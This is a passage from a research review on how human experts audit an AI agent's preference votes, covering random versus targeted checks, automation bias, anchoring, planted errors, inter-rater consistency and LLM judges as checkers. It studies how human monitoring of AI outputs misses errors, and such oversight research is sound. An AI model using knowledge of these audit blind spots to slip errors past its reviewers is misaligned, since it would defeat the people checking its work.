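If people had checked 101 of GPT-5.4's votes at random and corrected the wrong ones, accuracy would have risen by about 1.2 points. AURA raised it by 3.3 points, so its choice of votes and its inferences about the unchecked ones added about two points. The gains for the weaker judges are much larger and harder to interpret. Mistral's votes were no better than chance, so AURA was in effect replacing the judge instead of auditing it. AURA's reward model can also judge answers, but Zhang and colleagues didn't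 include its preferences as a baseline, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the human checks. As with RLTHF, the human labels came from existing datasets, here MT-bench and Chatbot Arena.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the choice of votes separately, using Gemini's votes on coding questions. In this test, the choice affected accuracy far less than how AURA used the expert's answers. Accuracy rose by 3.33 points when AURA chose the votes for review and by 2.80 when it picked them at random. The difference is about 15 votes out of 2,820, and the main results for this judge varied by 2.84 points between runs. With an untrained network, accuracy rose by 2.59 points with random picks and by only 1.17 with AURA's choices. When Zhang and colleagues removed the step that passes evidence between similar votes, accuracy fell to 53%, ten points below the judge's own.

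### Keeping some checks random

Random selection is also hard to beat when the aim is to train a language model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found this by comparing it with selection by uncertainty, using equal numbers of preference labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) favoured pairs with a large expected difference in quality, the opposite of close calls. Its method matched or beat standard datasets with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. Finding wrong votes is a different task, and close calls are still a sensible place to look for them. But a correction on a close call may teach the agent little, because the expert might have decided differently on another day.

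*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) deliberately includes checks on labels the model is confident about. A language model writes several solutions to each maths or physics problem, then labels a solution with the most common final answer as better and one with the rarest answer as worse. Some checks go to problems where even the most common answer appeared in few of the solutions. Others go to problems where the model was consistent but which look least like those where a check has already confirmed its label, on the reasoning that a model is more likely to repeat the same mistake on unfamiliar material.

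After four rounds, one model solved 43.6% of a set of school maths problems with *CoAct*, compared with 34.6% when the checks were chosen at random and 39.4% with the best competing rule. On harder problems, the same model did worse with *CoAct* than with random selection after the first round, solving 8.5% rather than 11.4%. *CoAct* also trains on unchecked labels and on new problems that the model writes, so the choice of checks may explain only part of its advantage.

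Checking unfamiliar cases catches only the confident errors that look unusual. In px-BO, the expert would check loops that don't closely match their stand-ins. Loops 4 and 15 had the same outline, though, so this rule might well have missed the error between them. With a random sample, nobody has to predict where the errors are. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of text labelling in the social sciences, describes a simple way to combine targeted and random checks. A second model predicts where the language model's labels are wrong, and people mostly check the labels with the highest predicted risk, but 10% of the labels they check are chosen uniformly at random.

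In the example with 500 votes, an expert who moves 20 of the 100 checks to randomly chosen confident votes finds about 33 errors instead of 40, but can notice when the agent's confidence stops being trustworthy. Suppose the agent develops a bias and gets 80 of its 400 confident votes wrong instead of 20. An audit of only the unsure votes would still find 40 errors. The 20 random checks would find about four errors instead of one. Twenty checks are too few to measure a low error rate precisely, but enough to raise suspicion about a jump of this size.

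The random checks also let the expert estimate the agent's overall error rate. Auditing only the unsure votes gives a correction rate of 40%, although the agent is wrong on only 12% of all its votes. With the mixed audit, the expert can scale up each group separately. Finding 32 errors in 80 unsure votes suggests 40 among all 100, and finding one in 20 confident votes suggests 20 among all 400. Together that makes 60 errors in 500 votes, or 12%. Dividing the 33 errors by the 100 checks would overstate the rate at 33%.

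The harm from the surviving errors depends on whether they share a cause. *CoAct* gives a formula that treats n unchecked votes with error rate e as equivalent to n(1 − 2e)² perfect ones. The 400 confident votes, 20 of which are wrong, are then equivalent to 324 perfect votes, so they are still well worth using. But the formula assumes that errors occur at random. If all 20 came from electrical spikes, as in the earlier example, the agent would learn to prefer spiked loops.

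Random checks can reveal such a cause over time. One set of 20 has about a 65% chance of including at least one confident error. Over ten similar batches, the expert would see about ten such errors, which may be enough to notice the spikes and write a rule that corrects them all. The random checks can therefore be worth making even though, by the earlier time estimates, checking a single confident vote is worthwhile only if an error there would waste more than 122 seconds. The threshold for an unsure vote is 17 seconds.

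In a mixed audit for px-BO, the expert could read the five votes against the current best in each batch of 15, plus two of the other ten chosen at random. Over a 50-round search she would read 70 votes instead of 150. If she began to find errors regularly among the random votes, she could go back to reading the whole batch.

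## Do experts overturn the comparisons that are wrong?

The estimates so far assume that the expert recognises every wrong vote she reads. Suppose instead that 30% of the agent's votes are wrong, and that in a full audit she catches 60% of those and wrongly reverses 2% of the correct ones. She then rightly overturns 18% of all votes (60% of 30%) and wrongly overturns 1.4% (2% of 70%), so the correction rate is 19.4%. After the audit, 13.4% of the votes are still wrong: the 12% she missed and the 1.4% she wrongly reversed. In a search with 150 agent votes, the audit would reduce the number of wrong votes from 45 to about 20.

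A correction rate of 19.4% is within the range that px-BO's developers reported, but very different agents could produce it:

| Agent votes that are wrong | Wrong votes she catches | Sound votes she reverses | Correction rate | Votes still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.4% | 100% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |
| 30% | 60% | 2% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 36.8% | 2% | 19.4% | 32.6% |

The agent in the last row is no better than a coin toss. px-BO's audited searches ended close to the all-expert searches, which is some evidence against an agent that bad, but the correction rate can't rule it out. A falling correction rate is just as ambiguous. If the agent is still wrong on 30% of its votes but the expert tires and catches only 30% of the errors, the correction rate drops to 10.4% and the share of votes still wrong rises to 22.4%.

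An error that the expert reads but misses is also harder to deal with than one she never read, because it now counts as approved. Fitting a separate model only to votes she has cast or audited, as suggested earlier, would not remove it.

Wrong reversals matter more as the agent improves. At these rates, an audit adds more errors than it removes once the agent is wrong on fewer than about 3.2% of its votes. Even in the earlier example, where 20 of the 400 confident votes (5%) were wrong, auditing all 400 would remove 12 errors and add nearly eight.

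### How strongly does a suggestion pull?

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured what happens when people review an AI's labels instead of labelling from scratch. The experiment collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, workers read excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York and marked the themes in each, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. A control group worked unaided. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels, one in a plain list, one in a list marked as coming from AI, and one already highlighted on the answer form.

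The suggestions didn't save time. Unaided workers averaged 54.3 seconds per annotation, compared with 66.2 seconds for those who saw highlighted labels and 78 to 78.8 for those who saw a list. The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain some of the difference.

The suggestions changed the workers' answers. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels in the control group and on 38% when the form highlighted them. Unaided workers found one theme, that people based their decisions on data, in 4 excerpts, while those who saw the plain list found it in 19.

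Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls with every missing or extra label. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided workers and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions in a plain list, even though its own labels were the same both times. Scoring px-BO's agent against its audited record would overstate the agent's accuracy in the same way. In the worked example, the agent agrees with the audited record on 80.6% of votes, although only 70% of its votes were right.

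Some of the movement may have been improvement. An excerpt can have several themes, and a suggestion may remind a worker of one she overlooked. An expert voting on a comparison already sees both possible answers, so a reminder would help her less. The workers also agreed only weakly with one another before they saw any suggestions, and people probably defer more readily when a question has no clear answer. Most importantly, they were crowdworkers labelling themes rather than experts comparing pairs, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that specialists might be less easily swayed.

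### Do experts hold firmer?

Experience helps experts overturn wrong suggestions, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, the same 30% as in the worked example. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

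If those rates held across the 40 mammograms, the very experienced radiologists rated about 71% of them correctly, compared with 70% if they had accepted every suggestion. They corrected nearly half of the wrong suggestions but also rejected almost a fifth of the right ones. The scale has several neighbouring categories that are easy to confuse, so an expert choosing between two loops should overturn a smaller share of correct votes, though 2% may be too low an estimate. The experiment also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so some of the gap may come from the right suggestions helping. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the figures describe how people respond to supposed AI advice and can't be applied directly to a working product.

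*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study that used a commercial product, did measure unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and again with AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the median share detected fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 healthy cases where the AI had raised a false alarm, the median share correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Both changes would follow if the readers had simply become less willing to call patients back in the second round. But they also looked at fewer places per second on the missed cancers (0.44 against 0.47), which fits the idea that an image without a warning gets less scrutiny. If so, an audit screen that highlighted the agent's unsure votes might make the expert less careful with the confident ones.

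Doctors make similar mistakes with written advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, gave 44 physicians six cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT that they could use or ignore. All had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases, and they scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the rest. These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors did not lower scores on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

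Checking finished drafts is the task most like an audit. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked primary care doctors to review AI-written draft replies to patients, some containing planted errors. The doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. An expert who missed two-thirds of the errors in the worked example would overturn 11.4% of the votes and leave 21.4% wrong.

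How often people catch an AI's errors depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 crowdworkers checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions. They caught 82% of the figures with a spelling mistake, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that they could see only by applying the definitions in the instructions. A wrong vote in px-BO resembles this last kind, because the expert can find it only by applying her own standard to the two loops.

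Beck and colleagues also found that workers made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right figure. They left more errors uncorrected but changed fewer correct figures to wrong ones, so accuracy hardly changed. In px-BO, experts only have to enter a vote's serial number to correct it, which is little work, but approving a vote takes none. A screen that required one keypress for either decision would remove that difference in effort.

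Not every expert defers too much. In one trial reviewed in *Man and machine* (2026), judges departed from an algorithm's recommendation about 30% of the time. But in another study, only some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm. Those who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct. A high correction rate therefore doesn't prove that an audit is good either.

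### When the expert moves towards the agent

Moving towards an AI's answer can be sensible. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. A common measure of the pull is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

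A pathologist who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. The AI's influence grew under time pressure, and more experienced experts relied on it less. In about 7% of cases, the AI's advice led experts to change a correct estimate to an incorrect one, but overall the experts became more accurate.

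That benefit exists because the images have a true percentage of tumour cells, and two imperfect estimates of it are often better than one. In the microscopist's case, the goal is to record her own preference, so moving towards the agent's answer makes the record less accurate, unless she had made a mistake that the agent's answer corrects.

People's preferences can change without anyone noticing. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that would represent them in decisions about household energy. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from a survey, and the person corrected it in an interview. The person and the agent then answered the same three questions, for instance whether suppliers should be able to limit a home's power in return for a discount. If the answers differed too much, the system updated the description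 from the person's comments and tried again.

Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one agreed somewhat and one strongly disagreed. Fell then put new scenarios to people and agents separately. Some agents took the same side as their person every time, and others almost never did. People sometimes chose neither side, while the agents always chose one, usually strongly. On a proposal to slow down car charging when renewable power was scarce, whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person against.

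Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants had mostly seen their agent succeed, because each failure in the interview led to a revision and another try, and nobody showed them the results on the new scenarios. They had also helped build the agent, and people tend to favour what they have made. An expert who has corrected an agent through ten audits may trust it for the same reasons.

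In the interviews, people sometimes came to agree with their agent by changing their own views. One man had opposed automatic control of his appliances, but after reading his agent's answer, he decided that he objected only to other people controlling them. Others called the agent's answer better than their own, and some adopted it. Agreement alone therefore doesn't reveal whether the agent changed, the person changed, or both did.

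Fell doesn't conclude that the real agreement was low. Few participants had settled views on energy tariffs, and people answer such questions differently from one occasion to the next, so the later survey isn't a stable ground truth. The agents' shared habits are better evidence of a problem, because that evidence doesn't depend on any one survey answer being right. The agents were more decisive than the people and much more like one another, which no participant could have noticed from a single agent. Twelve people are too few to estimate how common any of this is.

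The microscopist probably has firmer views about loops than most people have about tariffs. But px-BO searches for loops unlike those she has seen, so she may form her views of them during the audit, after seeing the agent's vote. If she then corrects the agent less often, we can't tell from the record whether it has learned her preferences or she has adopted its preferences.

### Judging before seeing the agent's vote

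The most direct remedy is for the expert to vote before she sees what the agent chose. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) gives some idea of how much the order matters. People read background information before estimating a quantity, and saw an anchor (a suggested number) either before or after the background. The researchers divided the distance between the estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so zero means that a person repeated the anchor. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came second. Reading the background first weakened the anchor's pull but probably didn't remove it. Unlike an expert who votes first, though, these people had not committed to an answer before they saw the anchor.

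Experts can vote before seeing the agent's comparison and still make use of what the agent knows. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled text for attributes of the speaker, showed annotators the language model's output only after they had made their own decisions. An expert then reviewed cases with disagreements. In these cases, the labels that annotators had applied were nearly always right, but for many attributes the annotators had missed about half of the correct labels, and the model had found some of the missing ones.

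The drawback is that voting first on every pair would take the expert as long as having no agent. Voting first only on the 50 pairs that include the current best loop, where the agent is weakest, would take a third of that time. The expert's vote can replace the agent's, so she never has to see the agent's vote. The screen should also shuffle the pairs and hide which loop is the current best, since that would be a hint.

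*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreements between models to choose which pieces of text go to experts. The experts label them in random order without seeing any model's prediction.

Hiding only the source of a vote is unlikely to achieve much. The workers in Schroeder and colleagues' study followed the suggestions to a similar extent whether or not the list mentioned AI. The source may still matter to some reviewers, because Beck and colleagues found that people with a favourable view of AI overlooked more of its errors. But everyone in that experiment knew that the figures came from an AI, so it doesn't show whether hiding this would have helped.

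If a second model checks the agent's votes, those votes need to be hidden from it too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1 reconsidered 222 messages that an earlier model had misclassified. It got 21.6% of them right when it didn't see the earlier model's label and 11.3% when it did.

Voting first would also make it easier for the expert to admit that she can't tell. px-BO's audit doesn't give her that option, and adding a button for it might not be enough while the agent's vote is visible. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong. Offering money for accuracy made people with AI advice more willing to withhold judgement and more often correct. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, however, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference.

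### Planting known errors

Another approach is to slip some votes that are known to be wrong into each audit and count how many the expert overturns. This gives an estimate of her catch rate, which the correction rate needs beside it to mean anything:

agent's error rate = (correction rate − wrong reversals) / (catch rate − wrong reversals)

Here "wrong reversals" is the share of sound votes she overturns. With the earlier figures, the formula gives (19.4 − 2) / (60 − 2), which recovers the 30%.

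px-BO already has material for such a test in the expert's 20 starting votes. It could show them again with the winner switched, and remove them from the record after the audit. If she caught 12 of the 20, her catch rate would be 60%, but with so few the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The agent's error rate would then lie between 22% and 51%. That is a wide range, though it already excludes the comfortable reading that 19.4% of the votes were wrong and she found them all.

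The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. Beck and colleagues' workers would have done well on a test of misspellings but poorly on one of misapplied definitions. Switching the winner of a pair in which one loop is plainly better would overstate the expert's catch rate, and so could her memory of some of the pairs. She may also have changed her mind about a few pairs since the start, so approving a switched vote would not always be a mistake.

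Planting errors doesn't seem to be enough to make people more watchful. Beck and colleagues put errors in all of the first three tables for half of their workers, and in none of them for the other half. The two groups did equally well on the next seven tables. But nobody told the workers which figures had been wrong. An expert who learns after each audit that she missed four of the ten planted errors might respond differently.

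### Showing reasons and evidence

An agent could also explain its votes, but an explanation can make a wrong vote more persuasive. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this with crowdworkers who checked whether AI-written sentences were accurate. An AI assistant researched each sentence. Workers who saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence relied on it too much. Those who saw only the search results and the quotations it had selected did better, because this evidence helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

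The workers helped most on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the assistant was least confident. The assistant was right on 60.5% of these, while a majority vote of unaided workers was right on 71.3%. Across all the sentences, the assistant alone was 87.7% accurate. Replacing its verdicts on the 280 with the workers' raised this to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the workers had the evidence.

Explanations had a similar effect on estimates of sale prices in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025). Participants estimated each price alone, then again with an AI's prediction. Those who saw no explanation stayed closer to their first estimate, while those who saw a standard chart of how much each feature contributed to the AI's prediction moved closer to that prediction.

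Jain and colleagues review earlier experiments in which giving reasons for both sides reduced this pull but also made people reject more of the AI's correct answers. In an audit, the expert would therefore correct more wrong votes but also reverse more correct ones. Suppose the share of wrong votes she corrects rose from 60% to 75%, and the share of correct votes she reverses rose from 2% to 8%. If the agent is wrong on 30% of its votes, the share wrong after the audit would fall only slightly, from 13.4% to 13.1%. If it is wrong on 10%, that share would rise from 5.8% to 9.7%.

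A warning about particular answers has worked better in one trial with experts. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both aids together, the trial can't show which one helped. For px-BO, the other models would have to predict what this particular microscopist likes, which is much harder than detecting a doubtful diagnosis.

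px-BO does have evidence of its own that it could show without a verdict, namely the stand-in behind each vote. If the audit displayed loop 4 beside loop 15, the expert could see at once that they were a poor match, before learning which way any of the votes on loop 15 had gone. The display might not stay useful, though. As Jain and colleagues' workers became more practised, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate.

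## How can faithfulness be measured when experts are inconsistent?

The correction rate depends on which votes the expert reads, how many errors she notices and how strongly the agent's votes anchor her. A better test hides the agent's votes from her. A program randomly draws pairs of the kind the agent normally votes on and records the agent's votes. The expert then votes on the same pairs, and the agent's score is the share of votes that match.

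The expert's test votes must stay out of the agent's training, at least until the test is over. An agent trained on her vote for a pair can match it without having learned anything about other pairs. In px-BO, the test should also use the vote that the agent cast when a loop was new, because the agent then had to judge the loop from a stand-in, which is the hard part of its job. Later the loop has its own utility, and the agent no longer needs the stand-in.

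This test still treats the expert's vote as the right answer, although she might vote differently tomorrow.

### How often do experts repeat a choice?

Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured faithfulness for drug candidates in *Robin*. Robin is an AI system that reads the scientific literature, proposes drugs for a disease and analyses the laboratory results. It proposed 30 existing drugs for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. An LLM judge compared the drugs in pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model turned its choices into a ranking. To make the judge choose as specialists would, the team asked experts to compare candidates and gave the results to another LLM, which wrote the judge's instructions.

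When shown the same pairs a second time, the experts chose the same candidate as before 61% of the time, and the judge did so 88% of the time. Random choices would match 50% of the time.

A simple model shows what 61% means for an agent's score. Suppose the expert has a stable preference on every pair, and each of her votes departs from it with probability e. She repeats herself if both votes follow the preference or if both depart from it:

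(1 − e)² + e² = 0.61

The solution below one half is e ≈ 0.27. An agent that always voted for her stable preference would therefore match a single vote of hers only about 73% of the time. If the agent votes for her stable preference with probability f, its expected score is f(1 − e) + (1 − f)e:

| Agent matches her stable preference | Agent matches one of her votes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 73% |
| 90% | 69% |
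| 80% | 64% |
| 73% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% |

A second vote by the expert would score 61%. Under this model, an agent that scores 65% is a better guide to her stable preference than one more vote from her, even though 65% may look poor.

In the table, agents that differ widely in how often they match the expert's stable preference get similar scores, so a small error in the score means a large error in the estimate of how often an agent matches that preference. If an agent matched 65 of 100 votes, its true score could be anywhere from 55% to 74% by chance alone, which corresponds to matching her stable preference 61% to 100% of the time.

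The 73% ceiling is uncertain. Ghareeb and colleagues don't give the number of experts or repeated pairs in their text. Even if the 61% came from 100 repeated pairs, the ceiling could plausibly lie between 58% and 82%.

### What the simple model leaves out

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests that people are less consistent when their preference is slight, whereas the model assumes that the expert is equally likely to make a mistake on every pair. Ten people compared chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so not every change was a reversal.

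The ceiling is lower if the expert slips more often on some pairs than on others. At the extreme, she could have a firm preference on 22% of pairs and choose at random on the other 78%. She would still repeat 61% of her choices (the 22% plus half of the 78%), but no agent could match more than 61% of her votes on average. With 61% repetition, the ceiling therefore lies between 61% and 73%, and it reaches 73% only if she is equally likely to slip on every pair.

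The model also assumes that her two answers are independent. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, she will seem more consistent than she is. If her preference changed between the two answers, the model will count the change as an error.

Finally, slips may be biased in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. People who were less consistent across similar requests also gave lower harm ratings, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Removing the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. These were ratings by many people rather than comparisons by one expert, but one expert's slips could also be biased. If she tends to pick the larger loop when she is tired, asking her again late in the day is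 likely to produce the same slip.

Asking the expert to judge each pair several times, on different occasions, and taking the majority answer helps if her errors are independent. With e at 0.27, three answers per pair would raise the ceiling from 73% to 83%, and five would raise it to 88%. Repeating the judgements multiplies her work, so it makes sense only for a small test set.

### A consistent agent may not be a faithful one

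Robin's judge repeated its own choices far more often than the experts did, but that doesn't show it was faithful to their judgement, because a judge that always picked the first answer would also be consistent. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey of failures in AI evaluation, warns that when language models evaluate one another's evaluations, their verdicts can come to agree with each other while moving away from human judgement.

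Better evidence for Robin's judge is that, on average, 7.25 of its top ten candidates were also in the experts' top ten. Two random lists of ten from 30 candidates would share about 3.3. But the team doesn't say whether this test excluded the expert comparisons that informed the judge's instructions. The overlap also doesn't show how often the judge and the experts agreed on individual pairs, especially close ones.

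An expert's consistency can mislead in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues describe someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the researchers meant something broader. Her answers will be stable, so the researchers will never discover the misunderstanding by repeating the questions. They can discover it by asking her what she thinks the question means.

### How many pairs should the expert judge?

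The earlier figure was 59 clean checks because, if the agent were wrong on 5% of votes, the chance of 59 random checks without a disagreement would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If one check finds a disagreement, the total number needed rises to 93.

With an expert as inconsistent as Robin's, even a perfectly faithful agent would have only about a one in 80 million chance of matching her 59 times in a row. A disagreement rate below 5% is therefore the wrong target for her. Comparing the agent's score with how often she repeats her own judgements would be fairer.

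When there are some disagreements, the result is a range. These are 95% ranges from Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions:

| Pairs judged | Disagreements | Plausible disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2.8% to 30.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 400 | 40 | 7.4% to 13.3% |

Halving the range requires about four times as many pairs. A test of 100 pairs would require two-thirds as many votes as the agent casts in a full px-BO search, so such a test makes more sense for an agent that will be used on many films.

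Choosing between two agents can take much less work than measuring either one. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) compared two methods of producing 48 reports on forecasts of Singapore's electricity demand. The methods gave different answers on only five reports, and checking those five was enough to prove that they had tied overall. A full check then showed that each was right on only eight of the 48. An expert deciding whether to keep a retrained agent can likewise limit her judging to the pairs on which the old and new versions disagree. To find out whether either version is good, she must also judge pairs on which they agree.

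### Correcting for chance

A high score can also come from an easy test. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the expert and the agent each pick the left loop half the time, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. The 73% ceiling then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.47, so even a perfectly faithful agent would get a mediocre score.

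Kappa is most useful when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose the expert prefers the current best loop to the new one in 90% of pairs. Leaving ties aside, px-BO's agent always chooses the current best, so it agrees with her 90% of the time but misses every new loop she prefers. The agreement expected by chance is also 90%, so kappa is zero.

The calculation reveals this only if the answers are labelled "current best" and "new loop". If they are labelled "left" and "right" and the screen shuffles the two sides, the agreement expected by chance is 50% and the same votes give a kappa of 0.8.

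A low kappa doesn't always mean poor judgement. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of pairs, but kappa was zero because the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%. The test contained too few bad pairs to show whether either person could recognise one. Reports of kappa should therefore include the raw counts for each answer.

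### Can a second model do the checking?

An LLM judge could check thousands of agent votes, so the expert would only need to check the judge. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with having people check answers directly.

The direct method resembles the earlier mixed audit. People check random samples at each level of the model's confidence, then scale up the results for each group separately. This works even if the confidence figures are inaccurate. On a test where GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of questions correctly, 200 human checks estimated its accuracy with a typical error of 2.5 percentage points when larger groups received more checks, and 4.6 points when the checks were divided equally among the groups.

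The judge-assisted method uses the same kind of correction as the earlier formula for an expert who misses errors. It needs the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 40% of wrong ones and 80% of all answers, the agent's accuracy is (80 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 80%. People have to label some answers to measure the first two rates, and any error in those rates carries over into the result, however many judge votes there are.

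Choi and colleagues had eight models check one another's answers, which made 56 pairings of a judge with the model it judged. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairings on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. Even these figures favour the judge, because they are based on unlimited free judge votes and exclude the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to test it on.

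A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness here. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but a judge that accepted every answer would have been right 80.5% of the time. Using Claude Sonnet 5 would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

Bui and Mai found a similar gap between answering and reviewing. Two language models each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly on their own. Both then reviewed a third model's answers, 786 of which were right. One reviewer corrected 98 errors but made 122 right answers wrong, leaving 762 correct. The other corrected 93 errors and made 66 right answers wrong, leaving 813 correct.

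The questions in both experiments had known answers, but a judge of the microscopist's votes would have to predict her taste, and her inconsistency would also make the test of the judge less precise. By Choi and colleagues' formula for imperfect human checkers, a checker with an error rate of 0.27 needs at least 4.5 times as many checks as an error-free one to reach the same precision. If her reliability is unknown, one vote per pair is generally not enough to separate the agent's errors from hers, so some pairs have to be repeated.

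### Ties and near-ties

Some of an expert's inconsistency comes from forcing her to choose between loops she can't tell apart. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) lets her report no difference instead. It models the gap she perceives between two items as the gap between their utilities plus random noise. If the perceived gap exceeds a threshold, called the just-noticeable difference, she names the item that seems better. Otherwise she reports no difference. The system learns the threshold from her answers.

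Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If two loops are equally good, she reports no difference 38% of the time and picks each loop 31% of the time. If one loop is better by 1, she picks it 69% of the time, reports no difference 24% of the time and picks the worse loop 7% of the time.

The system also uses the threshold to avoid proposing comparisons that are probably too close to call. In simulations on seven test problems, where 10% to 34% of random pairs were too close to call, the system ended closer to the best setting, on average, than methods that forced a choice. When the simulated expert could always tell the difference, an existing method did better.

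Three operators then used the system to adjust a machine that makes plant-based meat substitutes. They compared each sample with the previous one while it was still warm. Over 30 rounds, each operator reported no difference two to four times. All three were satisfied with the final product, and none found a setting they preferred in one to four further attempts.

A test of faithfulness should count the pairs that an expert calls ties separately. Suppose an expert judges 100 pairs, calls 20 of them ties, and agrees with the agent on 68 of the other 80. The agent has matched 85% of her actual preferences. If she had to choose on the tied pairs too, the agent would match about half of those by chance, and its score would fall to 78% even though the agent hadn't changed. A faithful agent should give each side of a tied pair a probability near 50%. A program can check this even if the agent must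 always vote for one side.

However, annotators can use a tie button to avoid difficult decisions. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators called ties in anywhere from 0% to 25.7% of pairs. Those who called more ties agreed less with the group's consensus, which suggests that some of their ties hid real differences. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), which compares AI-generated videos, offers "Tie" and "Cannot Judge" as separate answers. The microscopist needs both options, because she can call two equally good loops a tie but can't judge a loop whose measurement failed.

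### When experts disagree with each other

Two experts can each be consistent and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two chatbot answers were. Individuals gave stable ratings when they later saw the same pair in reverse order. Agreement between people was much weaker. For overall similarity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and the measure corrects for agreement by chance.

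Adding raters makes the average rating more reliable. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that preference ratings for audio needed three to four raters per item for moderate reliability, and about nine times the cost of a single rater for good reliability. But averaging helps only if the raters are trying to judge the same thing. If one microscopist prioritizes low noise and another prioritizes area, the average of their ratings may not reflect what either of them wants.

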